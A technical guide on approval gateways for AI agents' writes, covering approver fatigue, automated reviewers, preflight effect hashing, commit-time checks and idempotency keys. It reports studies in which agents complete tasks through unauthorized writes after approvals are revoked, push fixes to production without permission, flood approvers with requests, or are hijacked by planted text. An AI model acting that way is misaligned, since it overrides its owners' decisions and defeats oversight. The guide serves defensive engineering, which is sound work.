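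In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they checked requests more carefully when the agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This suggests that such requests help keep approvers attentive. An approver who mostly sees harmless reads gets little practice at checking risky or unexpected requests.

Users can also switch the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written their own rule to allow some shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command. A system that prompts too often can therefore end up with no confirmation, even for the few writes that needed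 it.

### Asking less often

An obvious way to avoid overloading approvers is to ask them only about writes that matter. On AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, Kodathala and colleagues' gateway, ASU, asked for confirmation an average of 0.75 times per task, and the simulated approvers never refused a request they should have accepted. The average ranged from 0.3 to 1.6 depending on the kind of work. An approver can read that many requests, but a gateway that asks less often also lets more writes through without the approver seeing them.

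The researchers simulated this trade-off with an approver who became more likely to accept with each prompt in a ten-task session. Harmful actions succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gateway prompted for every action, compared with 62% with no prompts. Prompting only about amounts and new payees gave the lowest rate, 31%. Under that policy, 25 of the 31 percentage points came from actions that the gateway allowed without prompting, so the approver had no chance to stop them.

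The four-point advantage of selective asking may not hold, because the researchers assumed how quickly the approver tires and warn that the ranking of the policies changes with that assumption. The gap between asking about everything and asking about nothing is much larger, so it gives more reason to keep some confirmation, even if the approver tires.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reached a similar result with an explicit formula for fatigue. The simulated approver's reliability, the chance of catching a dangerous action, is

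r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of requests already reviewed and C is the approver's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the approver catches every dangerous action for the first 25 requests, 60% of them after 45 requests, and 20% from 65 onward.

Turan applied this to 125 coding-agent actions that a language model and fixed rules had scored for risk. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions for approval and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action for approval let 57% of the dangerous ones through. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72% for approval, so a fresher approver can usefully handle more requests.

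Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed formula and isn't a finding about people. Also, two thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous enough to need approval or refusal, whereas most requests in ordinary work are harmless. The simulation gives good reason to treat attention as limited, but its 64% figure doesn't show how often a real gateway should ask for approval.

Yan's experiment tested fewer prompts with real people. Participants worked under one of three arrangements:

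| Who decided | Participants | Unrequested actions blocked | Average prompts | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model allowed some actions, and the participant decided the rest | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The participant's own rules, with prompts where a rule said "ask" | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

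In the second arrangement, the model passed all seven unrequested actions on to the participant and removed only harmless ones. Participants had fewer distractions but blocked no more of the unrequested actions. Eighteen prompts in about eleven minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from filtering over a working day. It shows that people can approve unwanted actions even when they aren't tired.

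Participants in the third arrangement set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 at the time. Yan can't say why these participants approved more often than the others. The categories were broad, and "never" for spending would also have blocked the airport ride that the user wanted. But 23 of the 35 participants also chose "ask" for private data, a category in which every action was unrequested.

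The time savings were small. Writing the rules took time, so the third group's total was not reliably shorter than that of the first group, which spent about eight seconds on each decision.

Yan suggests that a system could notice repeated approvals and offer a narrow rule for the user to confirm, such as one covering messages to a single recipient. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because they may only reflect fatigue. The two views are compatible if the user decides on the new rule separately, but someone who has clicked "approve" thirty times may accept the proposed rule just as quickly.

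### Limiting how many requests an agent can raise

A compromised agent has a reason to ask often, since each request is another chance for the approver to make a mistake. ASU merges identical retries into one card and allows at most one pending card per session and three per user. Besides the lockout after three refusals, it limits each session to six calls a minute.

In the simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, an agent sent up to 30 different harmful requests in one session to an approver who sometimes missed a difference. At least one request got through every time without limits, and 45% to 60% of the time with them. Merging duplicates can't stop an agent that varies its requests, and the cap per user made no difference because everything happened in one session. Rate limits and lockouts left the agent fewer attempts, but the approver could still make a mistake on any one of them.

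Most developers would have to add limits on approval requests themselves. Kodathala and colleagues could measure such limits in seven agent runtimes, and none of them capped or slowed the requests. In the five runtimes with a built-in pause, one model response could leave 20 approvals waiting.

Turan's simulation shows why caps work better alongside selective confirmation. When the gateway required confirmation for 88% of routine actions, a harmful request that came after 50 routine actions got through 40% of the time. When it required confirmation for 26%, the approver caught the harmful request every time after 50 routine actions and began to miss it only after roughly 100.

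### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer doesn't tire, but it can misjudge what the user wanted. Wang and colleagues reviewed 21 production systems and argued that, as of April 2026, no deployed system relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Practice has since changed quickly. On August 14, Anthropic made its automated reviewer, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 12 interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, while scripted runs and the configuration for US health data still started with manual approval.

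Auto mode lets through read-only actions and edits inside the project folder, which version control can undo. A language model reviews the rest. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own words or the results that tools return. Anthropic withholds the agent's words so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and withholds tool results because planted instructions usually arrive through them. AWS warns that text that misleads the agent could also mislead the model checking it, and withholding this material reduces that risk. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer also performed worse when it could read the material.

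The review starts with a fast filter that errs toward blocking, and then a slower check uses written reasoning to re-examine whatever the filter blocked. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the second check reduced that to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the second check raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is only about nine cases, so the true rate could be considerably higher or lower.

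In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user is better placed to judge what they meant, provided that they read the confirmation prompt. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with the automated reviewer for high-stakes infrastructure.

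The automated reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than the testers in Anthropic's experiment. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that the reviewer had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate to just 89.6%. Inattentive people add almost nothing to an automated reviewer, so a second approval is worth requiring only from someone who has time to read the command.

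Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic found that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Independent testers also tried to defeat the system. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In an evaluation by Trajectory Labs, all 720 attempts to hijack the agent through planted text failed in auto mode. That result is only weak evidence about the reviewer, because Anthropic's latest models gave in just 0.09% of the time even without permission checks.

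A wrongful refusal is less disruptive here than it is with a human approver. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the job, so no one has to step in. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The person sees fewer requests, but they come from sessions where something has repeatedly gone wrong.

### Checking whether approvers still pay attention

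A company that relies on human approvers can measure their attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them, and tracking whether users disagree with the agent less over time. A missed error is direct evidence that the approver wasn't reading, whereas falling disagreement may only mean that the agent has improved. Anthropic's experiment also used planted errors. It changed only the text of the prompt so that approving the planted command would do no harm, and a company could take the same precaution.

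## Preflight hashing of the expected effect

Even an attentive approver needs a card that shows what the write will do, and some calls don't include that information. A payment call includes the amount and the payee, but a call to delete all accounts inactive since 1 January doesn't list the accounts, and the number it deletes depends on who has logged in by the time it runs. A gateway guarding such a write needs to run one preflight before requesting approval and another just before the write.

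### Ways to learn the effect in advance

In the simplest preflight, the gateway runs a query with the delete command's condition to list the matching accounts without deleting them. The list doesn't include further changes the deletion would cause. A cascade, a rule that deletes every record belonging to a deleted one, may also remove those customers' invoices, and a trigger may change other tables.

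To see those changes, the gateway can run the delete inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database makes permanent together or not at all. It checks what changed and then rolls the transaction back. Cascades and triggers run as they would in the real write, so their changes within the database become visible. But rolling back restores only the database, so it can't undo a call that a trigger has made to another service. The trial run also misses anything the application does only after a deletion is final, such as sending a farewell email. An open transaction can make other users of the same rows wait, so the gateway should roll back at once rather than hold it open while an approver decides.

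Some services offer their own dry runs. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, has two kinds. A client-side dry run only prepares the request on the user's computer, while a server-side dry run sends it to the cluster, which validates it, fills in default values and applies its admission rules without storing anything. Those rules can call other programs through webhooks, and Kubernetes rejects the dry run if a webhook's owner hasn't declared it safe for dry runs. A server-side dry run still covers only the request itself. When a user deletes a namespace, which is a named group of resources, Kubernetes then deletes everything in it, but the dry run shows only the namespace.

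Agent First CLI's *Signal Danger*, a guide for people who write command-line tools, proposes a deletion preview that reports how many resources are inside the target (47 in its example), their types, and whether the deletion is reversible. It recommends making simulation and approval separate options, so an agent can preview a write whether or not the write needs approval.

Terraform, which creates and changes cloud infrastructure from configuration files, can save a plan that lists each resource it would create, change or delete. Applying the saved plan carries out those actions. Terraform rejects the plan if its record of the infrastructure has changed since the plan was saved. But changing a server by hand in the provider's console doesn't update that record, so Terraform still accepts the plan. The plan also leaves some values, such as a new server's address, open until the provider assigns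 them, and it covers only what Terraform manages.

A test copy of the whole application can show more, because it also runs the code that sends emails and calls other services. Testers can capture those messages instead of delivering them. But the copy's data can be out of date, since one made last night doesn't include this morning's logins.

The agent's own model could also predict the effect, but a prediction is weaker evidence than any of these. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a related idea on 115 tasks by instructing three models to list all their intended writes before making any. The share of tasks in which Qwen 3.5 Plus caused unwanted side effects then fell from 24.3% to 13.0%. It also fell from 18.3% to 13.0% for GPT-5.4 and from 25.2% to 20.0% for Kimi K2.5, but those two differences could be due to chance. The experiment did not measure whether the lists were correct,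 and even an accurate list of calls may omit the effects of a trigger.

Many shell commands have no dry run, so a program has to work out the effect from the command's text. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, built a prototype that decodes the command, reads any local script it would run, and looks for dangerous effects such as sending data elsewhere or destroying it permanently. Commands it can't classify are marked "uninspectable" and referred to the user. On 1,330 documented ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, the prototype let 10.0% through without a warning. On 28,798 examples of normal use, it marked 87.0% as uninspectable. Weng traces both problems to the prototype's list of trusted programs. A longer list would mean fewer prompts but more unnoticed misuse. Approvers are unlikely to stay attentive if they are prompted for nearly nine in ten ordinary commands, so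 this kind of analysis suits a small set of known commands better than a general shell.

Every preflight method misses some effects, so the impact record should state what the preflight could not determine. An entry such as "emails: unknown" gives the approver a reason to ask. If the record omits emails, the approver may assume the write sends none.

### The check, step by step

The pseudocode below holds a write for approval and later tries to run it. The function `canonical` puts data in one agreed form, and SHA-256 is a widely used hash function with a 256-bit output.

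```
hold(call):
    record         = preflight(call)
    request_digest = SHA256(canonical(call))
    impact_digest  = SHA256(canonical(record))
    save call, record and both digests
    show the approver a card built from call and record
    if the approver accepts, bind the approval to both digests

run(call, approval):
    stop if the approval is missing, expired, revoked or used
    stop if SHA256(canonical(call)) != approval.request_digest
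    fresh = preflight(call)
    stop if SHA256(canonical(fresh)) != approval.impact_digest
    mark the approval as used
    write(call)
```

The gateway could compare the two records directly. It should keep both, because a digest can show that something changed but not what. The digest is useful because it is short enough to go into the value that the approver's phone signs. In ASU, from Kodathala and colleagues, that value covers the request digest but no impact digest, so a designer who also wanted to protect the effect would have to add one.

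When a check fails, the gateway should stop the write and return the reason. The example code from UT Austin does this, and also returns a snapshot of the current state and a new proposal that the program has prepared but not executed. The approver can then decide based on the new facts without waiting for the agent to start again.

Agent First CLI suggests a simpler way to link the preview to the write. The dry run returns a one-time token, and the real command works only with that token. This guarantees that a preview took place, but an agent can pass the token along without anyone looking at the preview. The token also doesn't detect changes made after the preview unless the tool ties it to the state that the preview found.

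If the dry run misses a trigger both times, the digests match and the trigger still fires. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their execution-grant profile, a set of rules for turning an approved action into permission to run it. The profile can require evidence and reject evidence that is missing, expired or contradictory, but it can't verify that the evidence is true.

### One form for the same record

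A hash depends on every byte, so two records with the same content but different layouts have different digests. For example, `{"count":37,"table":"accounts"}` and `{"table":"accounts","count":37}` are equivalent in JSON, the text format most tool calls use, but their digests differ because the fields are in a different order. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (RFC 8785) prevents this mismatch by removing optional spaces, sorting field names, and setting a fixed format for text and numbers. ASU applies the scheme to each call before hashing and leaves the agent's explanation out of the hashed data.

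Programs in different languages can compute different digests from the same data because they format numbers differently. Python's standard JSON library writes 480.0 as `480.0`, while JavaScript writes `480`. For 0.00001, Python writes `1e-05` and JavaScript writes `0.00001`. For ten quadrillion, stored as a floating-point number, Python writes `1e+16` and JavaScript writes out all seventeen digits. Both write 0.1 and 12.5 the same way, so a few simple tests could easily miss the problem. A gateway in Python and a bank's verifier in JavaScript might then compute different digests for an unchanged payment. RFC 8785 prevents this by requiring JavaScript's number format.

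That format relies on JavaScript's ordinary numbers, which can't distinguish 9007199254740992 from 9007199254740993, so two accounts with those identifiers would produce the same digest. The check would then accept the wrong account, which is worse than a false alarm. Records should therefore store long identifiers as text and amounts of money as whole cents or text.

RFC 8785 doesn't reorder lists, because their order can matter. But a database may return the same 37 accounts in a different order the second time, so the gateway has to sort them before hashing. Otherwise, the same set of accounts can produce a different hash.

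The record must also leave out anything that changes with each preflight, such as its timestamp. TYPO3 hashes only the pending calls because the conversation and its counters change in every round. Its developers also moved the computation into a single component shared by the screen that displays the calls and the code that verifies them. With two copies, a later change to one could leave them comparing different things without anyone noticing.

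A company that has to use several programming languages can share tests instead of code. *0003 aegis jcs 1 canonicalization* comes from a small project that implements its own canonical form in Python, Go, TypeScript and Rust, and automatically tests that all four produce identical bytes for the same examples. Its rule for sorting field names differs slightly from RFC 8785's. The difference matters only for rare characters, but a company still couldn't mix the two formats.

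### When the request stays the same and the effect changes

Suppose the call to delete inactive accounts matches 37 accounts at preflight, and the approver accepts the list. Before the write runs, two owners log in, and an import from an older system adds one dormant account. Now 36 accounts match. The request digest is unchanged because the call is identical to the approved one, but the different list of accounts changes the impact digest, so the write stops.

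The record has to contain the identifiers as well as the count. If only one owner had logged in, the count would still be 37, but it would include an account that nobody had reviewed.

*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this failure "stale consent" and tests a remedy called EffectGuard, which dry-runs a risky action, asks for approval of the result, and checks again immediately before execution. The experiment used 1,377 tool calls that language models had proposed in four controlled settings. When the approval covered a tool, a session or a set of arguments, 7.8% of the proposals led to an unsafe effect broader than the approved one. With EffectGuard, none did. The researchers also tried replacing every indirect reference in the arguments with a concrete value before approval. This worked well where it was possible, which was in only 49.0% of cases. Unsafe effects still occurred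 when a reference could later point to something else or the service filled in a default. Because the settings were controlled, these results are little evidence of how EffectGuard would perform with services whose dry runs leave out emails or triggers.

Deployed products have had the same fault. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories, all since fixed, about the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, an approval remained usable after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of an approved script. Rechecking the facts addresses this fault. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the approval had never covered what the product ran. Those cases needed an approval tied to the complete action, which the request digest provides. The advisories don't show how common either fault is.

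Santos-Grueiro also examined two widely used toolkits for building agents, LangChain (its approval component, version 1.4.4) and the OpenHands SDK (version 1.47.0). Neither rereads the approval policy or external state when an approved call runs. Developers who use either one have to add that check themselves.

### Whether agents notice by themselves

An agent could in principle recheck the facts before it writes. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks. The system prompt allowed each change only while the approval and its conditions still held. After the agent had prepared or first attempted the write, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a relevant fact. Depending on the run, the agent got no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often each model then completed the task through an unauthorized write.

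| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The totals for Fable are lower because its provider refused some of the requests. Without a signal, the agents couldn't have discovered every change, but an ordinary reading tool would have revealed the change in 14 of the 36 cases. GPT still made the unauthorized write in 8 of those 14 cases, Sonnet in 9 and Gemma in 13.

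The three stronger models almost always obeyed a notice, but only GPT regularly used the status tool, checking it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. Since most agents rarely check for changes themselves, the gateway has to do it. The message it returns when it stops a write is worth wording carefully, because a capable agent will probably act on it.

In the same study, agents did coding tasks that ended with publishing a fix. In twelve runs by GPT, Fable and Sonnet, the owner silently revoked permission to publish to production, while the release service checked only whether the code was current. All twelve fixes went to production. In another twelve runs, the service also checked the permission, and no fixes went to production. In eleven of those runs, the agent then published to a staging system, which its instructions named as the fallback and which it had separate permission to use.

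### Closing the gap between check and write

The pseudocode above still leaves a gap between the second preflight and the write, during which another account could become inactive or an administrator could revoke the approval. The gap may last only milliseconds, but on a busy system that is long enough for a change. Santos-Grueiro therefore treats any preflight result as provisional until the service checks it in the same indivisible step as the write.

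If all the data are in one database, the gateway can put the check and the write in one transaction. The transaction needs a strict enough isolation level, the setting that controls which changes by other users it can read. At the default level of many databases, each command reads the latest data, so the delete could match an account that the check did not. Locking the 37 accounts wouldn't prevent this, because a 38th could still appear. The strictest level, serializable, does prevent it, though the database may cancel the transaction and make the gateway start again.

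A conditional write is an alternative for a single object. Many web services give each version of an object a label called an ETag. The gateway sends the label it received at preflight in the If-Match header, and the service rejects the write if the label is out of date. A database can do the same with a version number in each row, by updating invoice 4711 only if its version is still 7. If no row changes, another write has changed the invoice since preflight.

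The version covers only the object that carries it. In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, an agent prepares a software release, and its owner then revokes the approval. The software and its destination haven't changed, so If-Match succeeds and the release goes out without permission. The same atomic check has to include the approval. An earlier version of the software from TYPO3 verified its digest before claiming the approval, so the record it compared against could already have changed.

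Checking each condition separately can let an unauthorized write through. Suppose approval 3 applies to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then changes to version 8, and someone grants approval 4 for that version but later revokes it. A check for a valid approval passes because of approval 3, and a check for an approval of the current version passes because of approval 4, although no valid approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro's design, commit-time authorization, requires a single approval to meet every condition, and machine-checked proofs confirm that the rule works in a model where those who issue approvals are honest. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related gate that checks an action against a trusted snapshot of its target and requires all the permissions to refer to the same action.

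When the approval and the data are in different services, no ordinary transaction covers both. Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a reservation for one exact effect on one version of the data. The reservation works once and expires soon, and the service holding the data uses it up as part of the write. But it stays valid until it expires, even if the owner revokes the approval. Santos-Grueiro's checking component added less than one millisecond on average compared with a direct check, on a path that took 47 to 57 milliseconds in total.

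A fixed list of identifiers can prevent much of the mismatch between the approved effect and the actual one without a strict transaction. For the inactive accounts, the gateway replaces the general command with one that deletes each of the 37 approved accounts only if it is still inactive. The command can't delete the imported account, which isn't on the list, and the condition protects the two accounts whose owners had just logged in. The command therefore deletes 35 accounts, all of which the approver had seen. The same method works for an email to a group, which has no version to compare. The gateway can replace the group's name with its members' addresses before it asks for approval.

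*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) describes a prototype of the same name that combines several of these checks. When the write happens, the prototype reloads the exact approved request. If permission depends on data that can change, it also requires the service to enforce a version, an ETag or a lock. The researchers took actions from four other agent setups, three of which had their own defenses, and interfered with each action after its approval in five ways, such as by altering the request or the data. Without AID-Guard, 12 of these 20 attempts led to an unsafe effect, four led to a duplicate, and the service itself rejected the other four. AID-Guard blocked all 20 and let through the eight legitimate actions in the comparison. In the test mode of the payment company Stripe, 210 trials with valid, repeated and conflicting requests all ended as the researchers had predicted.

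A complete operation took a median of 6.8 seconds with AID-Guard and 2.9 seconds without it. Most of the added time went into repeating the permission checks and saving each step durably. Santos-Grueiro measured a much smaller delay, which suggests that most of the added time comes from slow implementation rather than from rechecking itself.

Wu and colleagues issue a separate grant for each approved action and check its validity again when the agent presents it. To test whether a grant could be used only once, they ran 100 trials in which 32 attempts to use the same grant arrived at once. Exactly one attempt succeeded in each trial. Another 100 trials, in which someone revoked a grant while the agent was trying to use it, also ended in a valid state, as did 34 prepared decisions and 15 tests with changed or reused grants. The tests ran in memory on a single kind of transfer. They show that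 the rules are workable, but the authors don't claim that the software is ready for production.

### How often a digest goes stale

Stopping for every change has a cost, because each stop requires another approval. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how quickly the cost grows. Suppose relevant changes arrive at random at an average rate of r per hour, and approval takes T hours. The probability that none arrives in that time is exp(−rT), so the digest goes stale with probability

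P = 1 − exp(−rT)

At 0.5 changes an hour, the chance that the digest is stale is 8% after 10 minutes, 39% after one hour and 98% after eight hours. If the gateway starts again after every stale digest, it needs exp(rT) rounds on average, where r is the rate of changes and T is the wait. That is 1.1 rounds with a ten-minute wait and about 55 with an eight-hour wait, so a write that people approve overnight might never run. Real changes aren't spread so evenly. Customers log in mostly by day, for example, so an overnight wait is less likely to make the digest stale than the formula suggests.

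A gateway can shorten T by rerunning the preflight when the approver opens the card. If an agent requests approval at 1 a.m. and the approver opens the card at 9 a.m., T is then measured from 9 a.m.

It can also lower r by recording less. A new profile picture changes the digest if the record includes a version number for each customer's entire row, but not if it includes only the account's identifier and whether the account is still inactive. Leaving out too much is risky, though, because the digest can't reveal a change to something the record omits.

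### Exact matches and approved bounds

An exact match fails even when a change only makes the effect smaller. If two of the 37 owners log in, the write would delete 35 of the same accounts, and the approver would be unlikely to object. An approved bound allows for this by setting limits within which the write may run. The table applies four rules to the case in which 36 accounts match and one of them is new.

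| What the approver accepted | What happens |
|---|---|
| Exactly these 37 accounts | The write stops |
| At most 40 accounts | The write deletes all 36, including the new one |
| At most 40 accounts, all from this list | The write stops, because the new account isn't on the list |
| The accounts on this list that are still inactive | The write deletes 35 |

A cap on the number of deletions protects against a disaster, such as a condition that suddenly matches every customer, but only the list protects against deleting a few wrong records. The cap of 40 adds nothing to a list of 37, though it would if the approver had accepted a list of more than 40 candidates.

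Under the third rule, logins alone no longer stop the write. If only one in ten relevant changes adds an account that isn't on the list, the effective rate falls from 0.5 to 0.05 an hour, and the chance of a stop during an eight-hour wait falls from 98% to 33%.

Comparing hashes shows only whether two inputs are identical, so it can't test whether 35 accounts fall within a list of 37. When the approval sets a bound, the approver signs the bound's digest, and the gateway compares the fresh record with the bound field by field. This is easy for lists and amounts, but free text is as hard to limit here as in a standing grant, so exact matching is still safer for free text.

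In the tests reported in *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, requiring an unchanged snapshot prevented all unsafe writes but also blocked harmless ones. EffectGuard, which checks whether the new effect lies within the approved one, also prevented all unsafe writes in these tests and blocked no harmless ones.

Tong and colleagues measured how much strict request matching can reduce task completion. They allowed agents to make only the calls in a benchmark's reference solutions, once each and with exactly the same arguments. With AID-Guard enforcing this rule, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 20 of 48 harmless tasks, compared with 41 without it, and Qwen3 Max completed 25 instead of 42. Of the 38 failures that occurred only with AID-Guard, 33 involved a call to an expected function with different arguments. Some of those differences may have been harmless, such as different wording for the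 same message.

In a separate experiment, the researchers compared the exact rule with one that fixed the type of call but allowed three uses. Under the second rule, completed tasks rose from 12 to 22 for DeepSeek and from 17 to 26 for Qwen, though the size of the gain is uncertain because the models' answers vary from run to run. No unsafe effect occurred in 864 attack runs across all the rules they tried. However, the attacks rarely worked even on unprotected agents, which in the first experiment produced only one unsafe effect in 144 runs with DeepSeek and seven with Qwen. A harder test gives better evidence for the protection itself. The researchers submitted 44 harmful sequences directly, without first having to trick a model into producing them, and AID-Guard blocked all of them and accepted all 44 legitimate counterparts.

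### Comparing the prediction with the result

After the write runs, the gateway can check the preflight's prediction against the actual effects. The UT Austin lecture describes a receipt that stores the predicted and observed effects together, and the agent's own report doesn't count as evidence of either. If the preflight predicted 35 deleted accounts and the write also deleted 52 invoices, the developers have found a cascade that their query missed. They can add it to the preflight so that the next approver sees the affected invoices on the card.

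## How idempotency keys make a repeated write harmless

A gateway can compare a write's predicted and actual effects only after it has confirmed that the write ran. Suppose it sends the €480 payment to the bank and gets no reply within thirty seconds. The request may never have reached the bank, the bank may still be processing it, or the bank may have paid the plumber and sent a reply that got lost. The gateway can't tell these cases apart without a reply.

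Reconnecting doesn't show whether a write took effect, and some error messages don't either. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to treat the outcome as unknown when a request returns a 500 server error, because the operation may have had side effects before it failed. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, trace the problem to the use of two channels. A call changes the world through one, and the agent learns about the change through the other, which can fail separately.

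Without an idempotency key, a caller that sends a payment request only once risks the payment never happening. If the caller resends the request until it gets a reply, the payment happens at least once but perhaps several times. With a key, the caller can keep resending because the service carries out only one of the copies.

Some writes are harmless to repeat even without a key, as long as nothing else changes the value in between. Setting a customer's credit limit to $500 twice leaves it at $500, whereas raising it by $20 twice adds $40. But if a colleague raises the limit to $800 between the two attempts to set it, the second attempt puts it back to $500. With a key, the service would recognize the repeat and leave the limit at $800.

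*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) proposes a standard way to send keys over HTTP. It is a working draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and version 08, dated 22 October 2026, expires on 25 April 2027. It warns that a client can't assume an unfamiliar server will respect the key, so adding one to every request won't prevent duplicate writes on services that ignore it. Services that do accept keys expect them in different places. PayPal, for example, has its own header name, and Square expects the key in the request body.

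### Layers that can repeat a write

At least five layers of an agent system can send a write again, often without knowing what the others have done.

| Layer | Why it repeats the write | What happens to the key if nobody has saved one |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP client | No reply, or a temporary error | The client may generate a key and reuse it, but only within one call |
| Tool wrapper, the code that turns a tool call into a request | The client gave up | A new client call gets a new key |
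| Agent runtime | The tool reported a failure | Running the tool again produces a new key |
| Crash recovery | The process stopped before it saved the result | The key disappeared with the process's memory |
| The model | It read an error message and decided to try again | The new tool call looks like a new request |

Stripe's example configuration allows two automatic retries, so one client call can produce three requests. If the tool wrapper and the model also try three times each, the attempts multiply, and the bank can receive 27 requests for one payment. A key generated by the client covers only the three requests from one call, so Stripe tells developers whose programs retry across separate calls or restarts to save their own key and send it with every attempt.

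Crash recovery repeats writes by design. AWS's *Idempotency and retries* describes software that saves the result of each finished step so that a workflow can resume after an interruption. By default, the software reruns any step that was interrupted partway. In another mode, it confirms that it has recorded the start of a step before running it, and doesn't automatically rerun the step after an interruption. A separate retry rule can still repeat the step, so AWS advises turning retries off for a payment that has no idempotency key. AWS says this combination runs the step exactly once, but "at most once" is more accurate because the process may stop after recording the start and before making the payment.

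The other layers retry by resending a saved request. As tianpan.co's *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* points out, the model instead reads the error and writes a new tool call, which may reword a text, round a number differently or add a field. The new call can therefore mean the same thing as the old one without matching it.

Idempotency keys don't protect the service from the extra traffic that retries create. If many clients' requests fail at once, the clients may all retry at once and overload the service again. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* recommends waiting longer after each failure and adding a random delay, so that the retries spread out.

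### What the service does with a key

The pseudocode below handles a write that changes only the service's own database, such as a transfer between two accounts at the same bank. As before, `canonical` puts the call in one agreed form before hashing.

```
handle(caller, key, call):
    digest  = SHA256(canonical(call))
    claimed = insert_if_absent(caller, key, digest, "pending")

    if not claimed:
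        record = read(caller, key)
        if record.digest != digest:     return error 422, "key already used"
        if record.status == "pending":  return error 409, "still running"
        return record.result

    begin transaction
        result = perform(call)
        save(caller, key, "done", result)
    commit
    return result

regularly:
    delete finished records older than the published limit
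```

Claiming the key, like consuming an approval, has to be a single indivisible step. A uniqueness rule in the database ensures that only one insertion succeeds when two copies of the payment arrive together. The other copy gets the 409 error, which in the IETF draft means that the original request is still running. The caller should wait and retry with the same key. Stripe warns that using a new key at this point can start a second operation.

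The server returns the 422 error when a key arrives with different arguments. If a caller reused the plumber's key for a €4,800 payment, returning the old result would suggest that the larger payment had gone through. Amazon's EC2, which rents out virtual servers, returns an error named IdempotentParameterMismatch in this case, according to AWS.

Jena and colleagues let the service compute a request's "fingerprint" from the whole content or from selected fields. If the service compares only the payee and the amount, a payment whose reference changes from "Invoice 211" to "invoice no. 211" still counts as a repeat. But if the model had corrected a wrong invoice number, the service would also ignore the correction and return the old result. For most writes by agents, an error is safer because it alerts the runtime that the two calls differ.

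Each record is tied to both a caller and a key. Otherwise, someone who guessed another customer's key could retrieve the stored response to that customer's request. The IETF draft recommends combining the key with information about the client that only the service knows. It also recommends keys that are hard to guess, and Stripe advises against putting email addresses or other personal data in them.

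### The effect and its record have to commit together

When the service pays the plumber, it moves the money and marks the key as done. If it moves the money first and crashes before marking the key, a retry moves the money again. If it marks the key first and crashes before moving the money, every retry returns a success message for a payment that never happened.

The remedy that AWS engineer Malcolm Featonby gives in *Making retries safe with idempotent APIs* is for the service to record the key and make all the related changes in one all-or-nothing operation (article reproduced in a reader's notes on Hypothesis, 2021). The pseudocode does this by putting the transfer and the "done" mark in the same transaction.

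The "pending" mark does survive a crash, because the service saves it before the transaction, so every retry would get a 409 error indefinitely. An AWS library avoids this by giving unfinished records their own expiry time, after which another attempt can take over. That is safe in the pseudocode, because the interrupted transfer had no effect. But the first attempt may still be running, so the service must also prevent it from committing after another attempt has taken over.

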